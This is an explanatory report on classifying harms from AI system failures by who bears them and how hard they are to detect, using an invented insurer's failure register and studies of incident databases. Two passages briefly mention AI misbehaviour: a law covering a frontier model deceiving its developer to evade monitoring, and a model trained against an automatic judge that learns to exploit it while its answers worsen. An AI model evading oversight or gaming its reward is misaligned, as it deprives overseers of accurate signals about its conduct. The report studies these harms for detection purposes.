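# Classifying harms from AI system failures by who is affected and how hard the failure is to detect

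## Failures, harms and detection: the basic terms and a worked example

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to answer customers, screen applications, summarise documents and decide claims. A failure in such a system can harm a customer, the staff who work with it, a regulator who relies on its figures, the organisation that runs it, or somebody who has never used it. Some failures set off an alarm within minutes, while others continue for months with every dashboard looking normal. Classifying failures by who they affect and how hard they are to detect helps people decide which ones to look for. This practice draws on reliability engineering, where engineers have long sorted computer failures by their consequences and by whether anything signals them, and on a newer effort by researchers and governments to collect and compare reports of harm from AI. The two fields use some of the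 same words in different senses, so this section defines the terms first.

### Failure, harm, incident and risk

A case involving Air Canada's customer-service chatbot shows the difference between a failure, a harm, an incident and a risk. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recounts how the chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist. The wrong answer was the failure. The harm was whatever the passenger lost by relying on that answer and, later, the airline's liability after a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against the airline. The tribunal's decision records an incident, as does any database entry based on it. The risk was the chance, on any day the chatbot ran, that it would mislead another passenger, combined with what that passenger stood to lose.

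A failure is an AI system not doing what it is meant to do, whether or not this hurts anyone. This is similar to the standard definition in computing, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). They defined a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. They judge correctness by what people intend the system to do, which may differ from the written specification. Suppose an insurer instructs an AI assistant to refuse claims without a receipt, and it refuses a customer whose receipts burned in a house fire. The assistant followed its instruction but still failed, because the people who wrote the instruction would have wanted an exception for this case. Avižienis and colleagues concede that people can dispute whether something is a failure, and may recognise some failures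 only by their consequences.

Harm is a loss or injury that a failure causes, and the affected party is the person, group or organization that suffers it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists four components of any AI harm: the AI system, the harm itself, the affected party, and a link between the system and the harm. Its example is a person whom a lender turns down for incorrect, discriminatory or illegal reasons.

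Failure and harm can each occur without the other. If the system misreads a claim and a clerk corrects the error before the letter goes out, the system has failed but the customer has lost nothing. CSET, by contrast, cites a 2019 scam in which criminals used a deepfake to take 220,000 euros from a British firm. The software did what its users wanted, so this serious harm from AI involved no failure in the sense defined here.

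An incident is a failure and its harm or near-harm, as recorded in a report or database. Definitions differ on whether to include near-harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, limits the word to events that lead to actual harm and classes near misses as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near-harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the competing definitions and finds the same split in law. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred. California's SB 53 also covers a frontier model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred. It makes sense for a study of detection to include near-harm,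 because an organisation can learn as much about its checks from a wrong decision that a clerk happened to catch as from one that reached the customer.

Risk concerns harm that has not happened yet. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. *Name it to tame it*, an explainer on the OECD's site, gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. Neither factor includes how long a harm would continue before somebody stopped it, unless the person estimating severity takes that into account.

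### Loud and silent failures, and how long they last

A failure is loud if it triggers an alarm or is obvious when it happens, and silent if it triggers no alarm and is discovered only through an audit, a complaint or chance. Recent papers use the terms in much this way, though each refers to particular alarms. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, study the gateway software that routes requests between applications and AI providers. They describe a silent failure as one that returns the web's standard success code and passes every health check, although the content is wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. It defines a failure as silent when the agent leaves its task incomplete with no error code, exception or slowdown. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*,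 describes a silent phase, during which a system is failing or has failed but every automated indicator stays green.

Older literature uses "silent failure" differently. Avižienis and colleagues use the term for a system that delivers no output at all, and they call a failure that comes without a warning signal "unsignaled". A website that has gone down is therefore silent in their sense but loud in the newer one. Wu describes a failure that was silent in both senses, in a personal assistant that answered over messaging apps. Its agent saved some notes in a file whose name the surrounding software reserved for a control signal. From then on, the model answered every message with only an acknowledgement code, which the software removed before delivery. The user received nothing for 13 hours, while every component worked as designed.

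Whether a failure is silent depends on both the failure and the checks around it. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known check would have caught, had anyone installed it. For example, a leak of personal data in a chatbot's answers can be loud at a firm that filters the answers for such data and silent at a firm that doesn't. Detectability therefore means how likely and how quickly the checks in place are to reveal a failure, and there are several ways to score it. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. The sample is small and includes only failures that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how many others continue undetected.

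Time to detection runs from the start of a failure to the moment someone able to act recognises it. The failure starts with the first wrong output, which may come long after the mistake behind it entered the system. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "dormant" until something activates it. A signal that nobody takes in does not count as recognition. One component of Wu's system could not find a file it needed, fell back to an unfiltered mode and logged the change. Nobody read the log entry, and the component stayed in that mode for five days. The time to detection therefore includes the days after the log entry as well as any before it.

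Duration is the time to detection plus the time to repair, which includes finding the cause. When an evening digest in Wu's system failed two days in a row, the operator received an alert with a generic gateway code and no reason for the failure. From then on, the operator knew about the failure but still had to find the cause.

Records are often vague about when a failure ends. The European Commission's reporting template asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, does not specify whether the end date is the day of the fix, the day the harm stopped or the day the harm was remedied. Duration, as defined above, ends at the fix, though a customer whose claim was wrongly refused may remain out of pocket long afterwards.

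Detection seems to take up most of a silent failure's duration. Wu estimates that it takes ten to a hundred times as long as the repair, but this estimate is based on one system with one human operator and may not apply to a large firm with slow release procedures. Wu also argues that every incident report should record how long the failure stayed silent and who finally noticed it, because those two facts are most of what an engineer can use.

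### An insurer's failure register

The worked example is an invented insurer whose AI assistant handles 2,000 claims a day and rejects 200 of them. The insurer keeps a failure register, which is an organisation's list of known or possible failures with the scores given to each. The register has five entries, which nobody has scored yet.

**The insurer's failure register (all figures invented)**

| Entry | What goes wrong | Who bears the harm | Harm while it lasts | Time to detection | Duration |
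|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims with photographs crash | Customers, through delay | 400 customers a day at €20 each: €8,000 a day | Under 1 hour | 1 day |
| B | The assistant rejects valid claims | Customers, through lost payments | 10 claims a day at €800 each: €8,000 a day | 180 days | 185 days |
| C | Summaries omit documents | Claims staff, through extra work | 5 minutes on each of 200 claims a day, at €40 an hour: about €667 a day | 90 days | 95 days |
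| D | The monthly return to the regulator undercounts complaints | The regulator | No figure in money | Not recorded separately | 12 months |
| E | The assistant overpays claims | The insurer | 20 claims a day at €150 each: €3,000 a day | 30 days | 32 days |

Repairs take five days for B and C and two days for E. For D, the register gives only one figure, twelve months of wrong returns, and does not divide it into detection and repair time. The third column is rough because some harms fit more than one entry. For instance, the insurer pays its staff for the minutes they lose in C, so one could list that harm under the firm as easily as under its staff. Fuller schemes of affected parties have to deal with such cases.

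A and B each cause 8,000 euros of harm per day. In A, the loss is spread across 400 people, who can each see that their claim has stalled, and the crash leaves a trace that engineers notice within the hour. B costs ten people 800 euros each. Their letters look like the other 190 rejections sent that day, and each of the ten sees only their own decision, which could be correct as far as they can tell. Nobody outside the firm can see the pattern, and inside the firm the only visible effect is that payouts are a little lower than they should be.

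That difference is why it helps to ask of every failure who bears the harm and who would notice it. Who bears the harm determines whom the insurer has to compensate or inform, and whether the people who run the assistant feel the loss themselves. With E they do, since the money leaves the firm's own account. Who would notice largely determines how long the failure runs. The two answers can also depend on each other. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the companies providing and deploying an AI system may be unable to detect some harms with diffuse effects, and that detection then relies entirely on reports from the people affected. If those people do not know that they have lost anything, they will not report it.

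A severity rating doesn't show who is harmed or how hard the failure is to detect. "8,000 euros a day" describes both A and B, but doesn't show who loses the money or how likely anyone is to find out. Most existing schemes separate these two factors from severity, but few cover both. Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions of harm, including severity and the type of harmed entity as separate items, but not detectability. Avižienis and colleagues make detectability and consequences two of their four viewpoints on failure, but have no separate heading for the party that suffers the consequences. Bajaj's scheme comes closest to covering everything, with separate fields for severity, detectability, time to detection and "blast radius", meaning how far the effects spread, from a single request up to the general public.

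Pandey and Singh considered adding severity to their classification but dropped it as redundant, because they think detectability almost entirely determines it. They argue that engineers fix loud failures promptly because monitoring catches them, while silent failures go on degrading the service. Their catalogue gives this claim mixed support. It lists five failures, two of them silent. One of the three loud failures was a retry storm, in which 100 AI agents retried their failed requests at the same fixed intervals and exceeded the provider's limits. A quarter of all requests failed permanently, which is severe by most standards.

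Much of the disagreement is about what "severity" measures. If it means all the damage a failure has done by the time it ends, then it depends partly on time to detection, and Pandey and Singh are largely right. If it means harm per day, the insurer's first two entries show that equally severe failures can have opposite detectability, though an invented pair cannot show how often this happens. The older literature has the same ambiguity, since Avižienis and colleagues suggest the length of an outage as a criterion of severity when availability is the concern. The register avoids the ambiguity by keeping harm per day and duration in separate columns. Any method of ranking the entries then has to combine them openly, so readers can check that it counts the 180 days exactly once.

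## Sorting harms by who bears them

The insurer's register lists customers, claims staff, the regulator and the insurer itself as bearing the harm. These four groups are enough for its five entries, but they leave out people who never dealt with the insurer, and they put a customer who waits a day in the same group as one who loses €800. Six classes cover most of the parties that an AI failure can harm. The classes need a few rules because harm often reaches more than one party and one party often pays another afterwards.

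### Six classes of affected party

Individuals subject to a decision are people affected when an organisation acts on a system's judgement about them, such as claimants, job applicants or benefit recipients. Many never use the system themselves. They typically lose money, an opportunity or their liberty, and may also be treated unequally. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), the guide to CSET's framework, describes a Dutch case that journalists uncovered in 2018. The tax authority's risk-prediction system had wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare-benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments, which pushed thousands of households into debt. The system also flagged immigrant families disproportionately, because it treated a second nationality as a risk factor.

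Teams working with the system are the staff who rely on its output or correct it. The harm to them is usually extra work, as in failure C, or blame for an error they passed on. Li and Bickersteth's *Existing Risks of Generative AI* describes the case of Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer who cited cases invented by ChatGPT in a court motion. The court denied the motion and Crabill faced legal consequences.

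Customers are the people or firms who buy or use the service. They suffer delay, wrong advice or the loss of their data. Failure A belongs here because the 400 customers are waiting for a service and nobody has yet judged their claims. The Air Canada passenger was also a customer.

Regulators lose accurate information, as in failure D. This harm has no obvious monetary value, and most of its effects fall on other people. A supervisor who sees too few complaints may put off an inspection that would have helped the insurer's customers.

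The organisation that runs the system can overpay, as in failure E, and it also pays for repairs, compensation, fines and lost business.

Outsiders are those who neither used the system nor were the subject of its decisions. Hoffmann and Frase cite a 2018 case in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. An outsider can also be a firm, a community or the public.

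None of the insurer's five entries includes an outsider, though failure B could easily harm one. If a customer damages a neighbour's car and the assistant rejects the claim, the neighbour, who has no contract with the insurer, may go unpaid. A register built from the firm's records will tend to miss such people because those records list policyholders.

### Harms that fit more than one class

The claimants in failure B are both customers and individuals subject to a decision. The simplest rule is to classify people by the role in which they suffer the loss. In B the loss comes from a verdict on the claim, so the claimants count as individuals subject to a decision. If a woman's claim stalls in the crash and the assistant then wrongly rejects it, she has suffered two losses and belongs in both entries. The distinction matters in practice because a person with a wrong verdict needs an explanation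 and a way to appeal, while a customer with a stalled claim mainly needs the service to work again.

One event can also harm two people in different ways. In the Colorado case, Li and Bickersteth record both Crabill, who used ChatGPT, and his client, who did not, as affected parties. They also record two harms, one to reputation and one to civil liberties. Listing each affected party separately keeps readers from overlooking the client because the lawyer's story is better known.

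Harm can also pass from one party to another. Hoffmann and Frase point out that psychological harm can lead to medical treatment, and so to financial loss. The register should list such harm under the party it reaches first, name anyone who bears it later, and count each euro once. In failure C, staff spend an extra five minutes on each of 200 claims, which comes to almost 17 hours a day. If the insurer pays overtime, it bears the €667 and the staff bear a longer working day. If the staff aren't paid for the extra time, they bear both the €667 and the longer day. Either way, the entry stays under claims staff, with a note of who pays. In failure E, the insurer loses €3,000 a day by overpaying, but if it later demands the money back, customers who have already spent it will have to repay it from other funds.

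Fines and compensation create the greatest risk of double counting. Suppose the insurer discovers one day of wrongful rejections, pays the ten customers the €8,000 it owed them, and then pays a €5,000 fine. The harm from that day's rejections was the €8,000 the customers lost. Adding the repayment and the fine would raise the total to €21,000, but the repayment only returns money the insurer had wrongly kept, and the fine is a penalty for a harm already in the register. The insurer's finance department will rightly want to know about the fine, so the register can show it in a separate column for the firm's resulting costs.

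The same rule applies to failure D, where it is more tempting to measure harm by the fine because no other figure exists. The size of a fine depends on the law, the firm's turnover and its conduct, so it is a poor guide to how much information the regulator lost.

**The insurer's register with classes of affected party**

| Entry | Class | Who else the harm can reach | Harm to enter, counted once |
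|---|---|---|---|
| A: crash on photographs | Customers | The insurer, if customers leave | €8,000 a day |
| B: valid claims rejected | Individuals subject to a decision | Outsiders to whom the claimant owes money | €8,000 a day |
| C: documents omitted | Teams working with the system | The insurer, if it pays overtime | About €667 a day |
| D: complaints undercounted | Regulators | Customers whom an inspection would have helped | No money figure; any fine goes in a separate column |
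| E: claims overpaid | The organisation | Customers asked to return money | €3,000 a day |

### How the published schemes divide affected parties

Published schemes classify affected parties differently, partly because they serve different purposes. Hoffmann and Frase want researchers to be able to combine data from several sources, so they define the affected party as broadly as possible. Their term, "entity", covers any person, place or thing, including companies, products, infrastructure, government agencies and the natural environment. Anyone who adopts the framework then writes a narrower definition.

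CSET's own version, which its analysts use to code the AI Incident Database, sets two thresholds. For tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, the affected party must be specific and potentially identifiable. For intangible harm, such as discrimination, analysts need only be able to describe the group by a shared trait or experience. Google's AdSense, for example, showed advertisements for criminal-record checks more often on searches for Black-identifying names. Nobody could list everyone affected, but the group is clear enough. In the insurer's case, the ten claimants a day in failure B are identifiable from the claims files. If the assistant also rejected people from one district more often than others, that second harm would fall on a group and meet only the threshold for intangible harm.

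The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups harms into harm to people, harm to organisations and harm to ecosystems. The third category covers interconnected systems such as supply chains, the financial system and the natural environment, which a firm can easily forget. These categories are too broad to organise a failure register. Failures A, B and C would all count as harm to people. D and E would both count as harm to organisations, even though the regulator and the insurer have opposite interests in whether the complaints figures are right.

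*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) classifies harms mainly by type. The taxonomy grew out of the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of more than 1,500 AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and issues. The taxonomy has nine broad types of harm, including physical, psychological, reputational and environmental, and 69 subcategories. Annotators can assign several harms to one incident and mark each as actual or potential. The definition of harm covers damage to "third-parties", which seems to exclude the insurer's losses in failure E, yet one of the nine types includes legal and financial harm to a business.

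AIAAIC's annotators use a separate list for the affected parties. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) gives the categories as artists and content creators, business, the general public, government, investors, subjects, users, vulnerable groups and workers. The list separates workers from users, which NIST's three headings do not. It also mixes roles with circumstances, so a disabled claimant could be a subject, a user and a member of a vulnerable group at once, and two annotators might reasonably choose different categories.

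A firm assessing its own risk may also leave out everyone else, a problem that two international standards address. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, a firm assesses risks against its own objectives and separately assesses the consequences for individuals, groups and societies. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on the second assessment. The insurer example shows why one assessment may not be enough. Until somebody discovers failure B, the insurer keeps €8,000 a day that it should have paid out, so the failure looks like a small gain on a narrow view of its finances.

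None of these schemes gives regulators their own class. They would usually fall under government or organisations, alongside bodies that have lost money. It is worth classing regulators separately because false information leads them to make wrong decisions about other people, and a register that records only financial losses will not include this harm.

### Who bears the harm in recorded incidents

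*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the largest hand-coded study of who bears the harms of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It covers the 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository in which a generative system was at fault. It leaves out the OECD's incident monitor because that monitor is compiled automatically and defines incidents more broadly.

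Two of the researchers trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. For each incident they recorded the kind of output, up to two affected parties, up to two harms, and every technical or human failure that contributed. Where a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a report described a chatbot that had persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

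Li and colleagues divided the affected parties into seven classes. Three of them interact with the system directly and intentionally:

- an individual end user acting in their own interests
- an end user acting as or for an organisation
- the developer or deployer

The other four do not:

- individuals beyond the end user, such as the unknowing subject of a deepfake
- organisations beyond the end user, such as a magazine that unknowingly receives AI-generated submissions
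- communities, such as visual artists
- society

Most incidents harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the system. The most common category was harm to autonomy, mainly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness, with 178 occurrences. All but one affected individuals or organisations other than the end user. Political and economic harms occurred 106 times and affected society in all but one case. Only reputational damage tended to affect the people using or running the system. Li and colleagues conclude that users of generative AI bear little of the risk, and that most of the harm falls on people who did not choose to use it and seldom share in the benefits.

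The causes also differed between the two groups. Malicious use, mostly with deepfakes, contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents (40%), so a large part of this evidence concerns misuse rather than failure. When the people harmed had interacted with the system, the most frequent cause was hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. Li and Bickersteth observe that faults in developing and evaluating a system, which are closer to failure in the sense used here, tended to harm the people interacting with it.

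One coding rule may have pushed the result towards outsiders. When an incident involved more than two types of harm, the coders kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the scale of the affected party. Harm to society would therefore tend to displace harm to a single user. The rule did not affect incidents with only one or two types of harm, so it probably does not explain the whole result.

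An earlier study came to the opposite conclusion. According to Li and colleagues, Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used large language models to classify 639 reports of incidents involving many kinds of AI, and found that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system and that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which they think causes harm in a different way from older systems. In support, they cite a study by Hutiri and colleagues of only 35 incidents involving speech generators, which also found that most harms fell on people who had not used the software.

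Li and colleagues' results support part of this explanation. Malicious use was the most common failure for systems producing images, video or audio, while hallucination was prevalent for those producing text. This makes sense, because the user of a deepfake tool is often the wrongdoer and the victim is somebody else, whereas a hallucinated answer first misleads the person who asked. But it suggests that what people use a system for is the important factor, and that whether the system is generative would matter mainly because generative tools make impersonation easy.

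Older kinds of AI have also harmed many people who never chose to use them, including the Dutch families and the Arizona pedestrian. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of incidents involving children, includes another case. In 2025 a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Li and colleagues would count that student as non-interacting, because he did not use the detector intentionally. Another coder might say that he interacted with it directly, since it scanned him. Li and colleagues describe the two studies' frameworks as similar, but a small difference in how they classify people like him could reverse the result.

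The studies also coded the reports differently, one with a language model and the other by hand. A fairer test would have the same coders apply one definition to generative and older systems over the same years. Until then, the type of AI could plausibly explain part of the disagreement, as could differences in definition and method.

The insurer has the same problem of definition. The ten people who lose €8,000 in failure B are end users if customers submit claims to the assistant themselves, but individuals beyond the end user if staff operate it. This is a good reason to classify people by the role in which they lose something. It also means the insurer can't directly use a percentage from either study to predict whom its own system will harm.

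### Measuring which groups a harm falls on

Counting incidents does not show whether one kind of harm falls repeatedly on the same groups. Vei and colleagues propose a score for this, called AIH (AI Harmonics). It needs only a ranking of the affected groups by how seriously AI can harm them, from least to most. Nobody has to decide that harm to one group is, say, three times as bad as harm to another. This is sensible because people who agree on the ranking often disagree about by how much the harms differ.

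The calculation starts with each group's share of the records in one category of harm, such as physical harm. A curve then runs through the groups in order of severity. The horizontal axis shows the cumulative share of records, and the vertical axis shows the group's rank divided by the number of groups. The AIH score is the area under the curve and lies between 0 and 1. Vei and colleagues present it as a version of the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, and say a high score indicates that harm is concentrated.

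With straight lines between the points, the area reduces to a short formula:

AIH = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

Suppose the insurer ranks harms by who bears them, from least to most serious: itself first, its staff second and its customers third. A category of harm that always falls on customers scores (3 − 0.5) ÷ 3, or 0.83, and one that always falls on the insurer scores (1 − 0.5) ÷ 3, or 0.17. These scores are far apart even though each category falls entirely on one party. A category that always falls on staff scores 0.5, and so does one spread evenly over all three parties.

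The score therefore measures how highly the affected groups rank, not concentration in the ordinary sense. Vei and colleagues nearly say this when they note that on ranked data AIH is a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, an existing measure based on average rank. The score can still help set priorities if its users understand that it depends mostly on how the groups are ranked. Vei and colleagues report that their results stay stable under different severity orderings, but this can hold only for similar orderings, since reversing the order turns a score of 0.83 into 0.17.

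Vei and colleagues tested the method on 816 annotations from AIAAIC and found the highest scores for political and physical harms. Annotators most often recorded harm to users and vulnerable groups. Harm to human rights and civil liberties, for example, had 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users. "Subjects", the closest group to people subject to a decision, had almost none in any category. Such people seem unlikely to escape harm, and annotators may have placed them under users or vulnerable groups.

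These counts also come from fewer events than a reader might assume. The annotations date from March and April 2024, when Abercrombie and colleagues were testing their taxonomy by having volunteers repeatedly annotate 39 incidents. The dates and shared authors suggest that the 816 annotations belong to that exercise. If so, a single incident that many volunteers annotated could noticeably change a category's score.

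### When harm to others becomes a cost to the company

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested the plausible expectation that harm to other people eventually reaches an organisation's own accounts, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If this always happened, a careful record of company risk would cover every class of affected party. The test used the annual and quarterly reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important.

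The study covers 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. It sorts the incidents and the risks named in the filings into the same 24 types, to check whether a company had warned of a type of risk before an incident and whether it did so afterwards. Language models did most of the coding, and on a sample of 100 incidents the main model agreed closely with a human coder. For 1,901 incidents, the data include filings from both before and after.

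For 950 of those 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk neither before nor after the incident. For 845 it disclosed the type both times, for 99 only afterwards, and for seven only beforehand. A general warning about the type of harm was enough to count as disclosure, so even these counts are generous. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents themselves.

How often filings missed the type of risk involved in an incident depended on who bore the harm. They missed it in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society. The rate varied even more by type of risk. Filings missed the risk in 33% of incidents involving system failures, such as errors and security vulnerabilities, but in 98% of those involving what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation and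 damage to the supply of reliable information. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that type of risk in the filing before the incident or the one after.

Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether this pattern could have arisen by chance because some companies disclose more risks than others. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. In the shuffled data, companies warned in advance of 29% of social system harms, but in reality they warned of only 1%. The overall share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

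The study's explanation is that a harm appears in a company's filings when someone can make the company pay for it. A person whose privacy a company has violated can complain or sue, while a harm spread over the whole public rarely gives any individual a claim. The evidence fits this only roughly. Companies disclosed fewer than half of the privacy and discrimination incidents, even though people can bring claims over such harms. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because no single incident matters much to a company of that size. The study also covers disclosures but not costs, so it can't show whether a company avoided a cost or failed to report one.

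Even so, the results give the insurer a strong reason to keep harm to others and costs to itself in separate columns. If it measured harm by its legal exposure, failure B would score close to zero as long as nobody discovered it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that authorities could use fines to turn more harm into company costs, which would narrow the gap between the columns. But fines still wouldn't be a good measure of harm. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a large company depends on its turnover.

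### Why incident databases miss slow harm

All these studies rely on reported incidents, and harms to some classes of victim are reported more often than harms to others. Li and colleagues expect the databases to overrepresent sensational cases, such as deepfakes of well-known people, and underrepresent problems from a system's design or testing, which companies have little reason to publish. They also expect few reports of unsanctioned AI use at work, since the people involved hide it. Li and Bickersteth add that privacy incidents are probably under-reported.

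Slow harms with no single event behind them are also unlikely to enter either of the databases that Li and colleagues used. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC specifies that it is sudden. Li and colleagues give the example of a gradual loss of human creativity and critical thinking, which researchers could measure only over months or years. They also chose not to guess at the long-term effects of the incidents they did have, so their coding omits those effects.

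This limitation affects their main finding about who bears the harm. They suggest that several cumulative harms, such as weaker critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation, may fall largely on end users. The outsiders in their data were mostly harmed by discrete events, such as a deepfake or a scam, which are easy to report. A record that included cumulative harms might show users bearing a larger share, and the gap between the findings of Li and colleagues and those of Velázquez and colleagues might shrink.

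MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has a similar gap. It uses a language model to rate each case in the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm, with five levels of severity from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". Ten of the kinds come from CSET's taxonomy, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse. MIT warns that the scale, which rates one incident at a time, misses harms that accumulate over many events, such as the displacement of workers. A "Negligible" rating can also mean that the reports mentioned no harm of that kind, so it doesn't show that no harm occurred.

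In their study of children, Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to an individual child, with 316 cases, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. They warn that this ranking does not mean that dependency is the smaller problem. They argue that reporting favours events that are acute, legally actionable and easy to tell as news stories, while dependency develops in private and rarely produces a single event to report.

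Two of their cases illustrate the difference. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The victims had never used the app, and the images were plain evidence of what had happened. In the other, a fourteen-year-old formed an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that such an exchange could end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. The case was recorded because of the death. Other children may have formed similar attachments and suffered less visible harm, which a database of reported events would not include.

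Databases can include a long-running failure once somebody has recognised it. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database in counting an ongoing episode and any later lawsuits as one incident. A database could therefore record the insurer's failure B after 185 days, as a single incident with 1,850 victims. It is unlikely to record the failure earlier, because no victim can see the pattern. Failure C would probably never appear, because newspapers are unlikely to cover five extra minutes spent on a claims file.

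Even when a database includes a slow failure, the entry may not show when the harm began, and without that date nobody can work out how long detection took. Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to date each incident from the day the harm began, but the records gave no start date for 865 of their 1,901 incidents (46%). For those, they had to use the date the database listed.

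## Measuring how hard a failure is to detect

Incident records often lack a start date, so an organisation that wants to know how well it detects failures usually has to take measurements on its own system. The simplest measures sort failures into two or three grades of difficulty. Finer ones estimate what share of failures the checks will reveal, or how many days an error is likely to continue before a reviewer finds it.

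### Grades of detectability

The coarsest measure divides failures into loud and silent. The insurer's failure A is loud and the other four are silent. This shows where the insurer lacks alarms, but it groups E, which took 30 days to detect, with B, which took 180 days.

Bajaj grades a failure as immediate if an alert fires within minutes, delayed if someone discovers it within hours or days, and silent if it comes to light only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The grades combine how long discovery took with how it happened, and these can conflict. In March 2023, developers noticed an unannounced change in GPT-4's behaviour. Their forum posts revealed it after about 168 hours, and Bajaj grades it as silent because no monitoring alert fired. She also describes a typical case, drawn from several companies, in which a system's answers grow longer and a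 team notices three weeks later while going through old support tickets. She grades failures of this kind as delayed, although no alert fired there either and detection took three times as long.

Recording the discovery channel and the time to detection separately is safer. Even then, three grades are too few for the insurer, because B, C, D and E all count as silent although their times to detection range from 30 days to several months.

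### A formal test for undetected failures

Bajaj also proposes a formal test. It assumes that every measurement an organisation has deployed, such as an error rate or a response time, has a range of readings that is normal for a healthy system. A failure is undetected if all of these measurements read as normal while the system is failing:

δ(s, M) = 1 if at least one measurement in M gives an abnormal reading in state s, and 0 otherwise

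Here s is the state of the failing system, M is the set of deployed measurements, and δ is detectability.

Whether Failure B can be detected depends on the choice of measurement. The failure raises the assistant's daily rejections from about 190 to 200, out of 2,000 claims. Chance typically moves the daily figure by about 13 in either direction, so 200 looks normal on a daily chart and δ is 0. In a 30-day average, the chance variation shrinks to between two and three rejections, so an increase of ten would stand out. The insurer would need a month of figures from before the failure, and the mix of claims would have to stay the same. Under those conditions, adding a monthly average to the dashboard changes δ from 0 to 1 without any new data collection.

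Bajaj points out that if δ is 0 and the measurements never change, the time to detection is infinite. In practice, people find the failure when they add a new measurement, review the outputs directly, or notice the harm in some other way. A failure that gets worse could also push an existing measurement out of its normal range, so the time to detection is strictly infinite only for failures that stay the same.

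The remedy depends on why δ is 0. Bajaj calls the blindness "incidental" if the system's observable signals would reveal the failure but nobody has installed the necessary check, in which case the remedy is to install it. Failure C is probably of this kind, because a simple program could compare the documents in each claims file with those in the summary. Failure D may be too, if the insurer keeps a complaints log that it can compare with its monthly return.

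If no available signal could reveal the failure, the blindness is "structural". More charts of the same signals would not help, so the organisation needs a different kind of measurement. In one of Bajaj's examples, a language model is trained with an automatic judge that scores its answers. The model can learn to exploit the judge, so that its scores rise just as they would in successful training while its answers get worse. To detect this, people have to compare the answers directly. She notes that developers frequently omit this comparison or leave it until the end of training.

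It can be hard to tell whether a blindness is structural or incidental. Bajaj classes a bug in TRL, a widely used software library for training language models, as structural. The code should have applied a correction to each token, or fragment of text, separately, but in one setting it used the average over the whole sequence. The usual training measurements looked healthy, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification. Yet Bajaj also says an audit of the per-token values could detect the bug. Those values exist inside the training run, so by her own definition the blindness looks incidental. The classification depends on whether "available signals" means the figures people normally watch or everything they could inspect. An organisation should probably use the wider meaning, because otherwise it may call a failure undetectable when someone could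 find it by reading the code.

### The detection score

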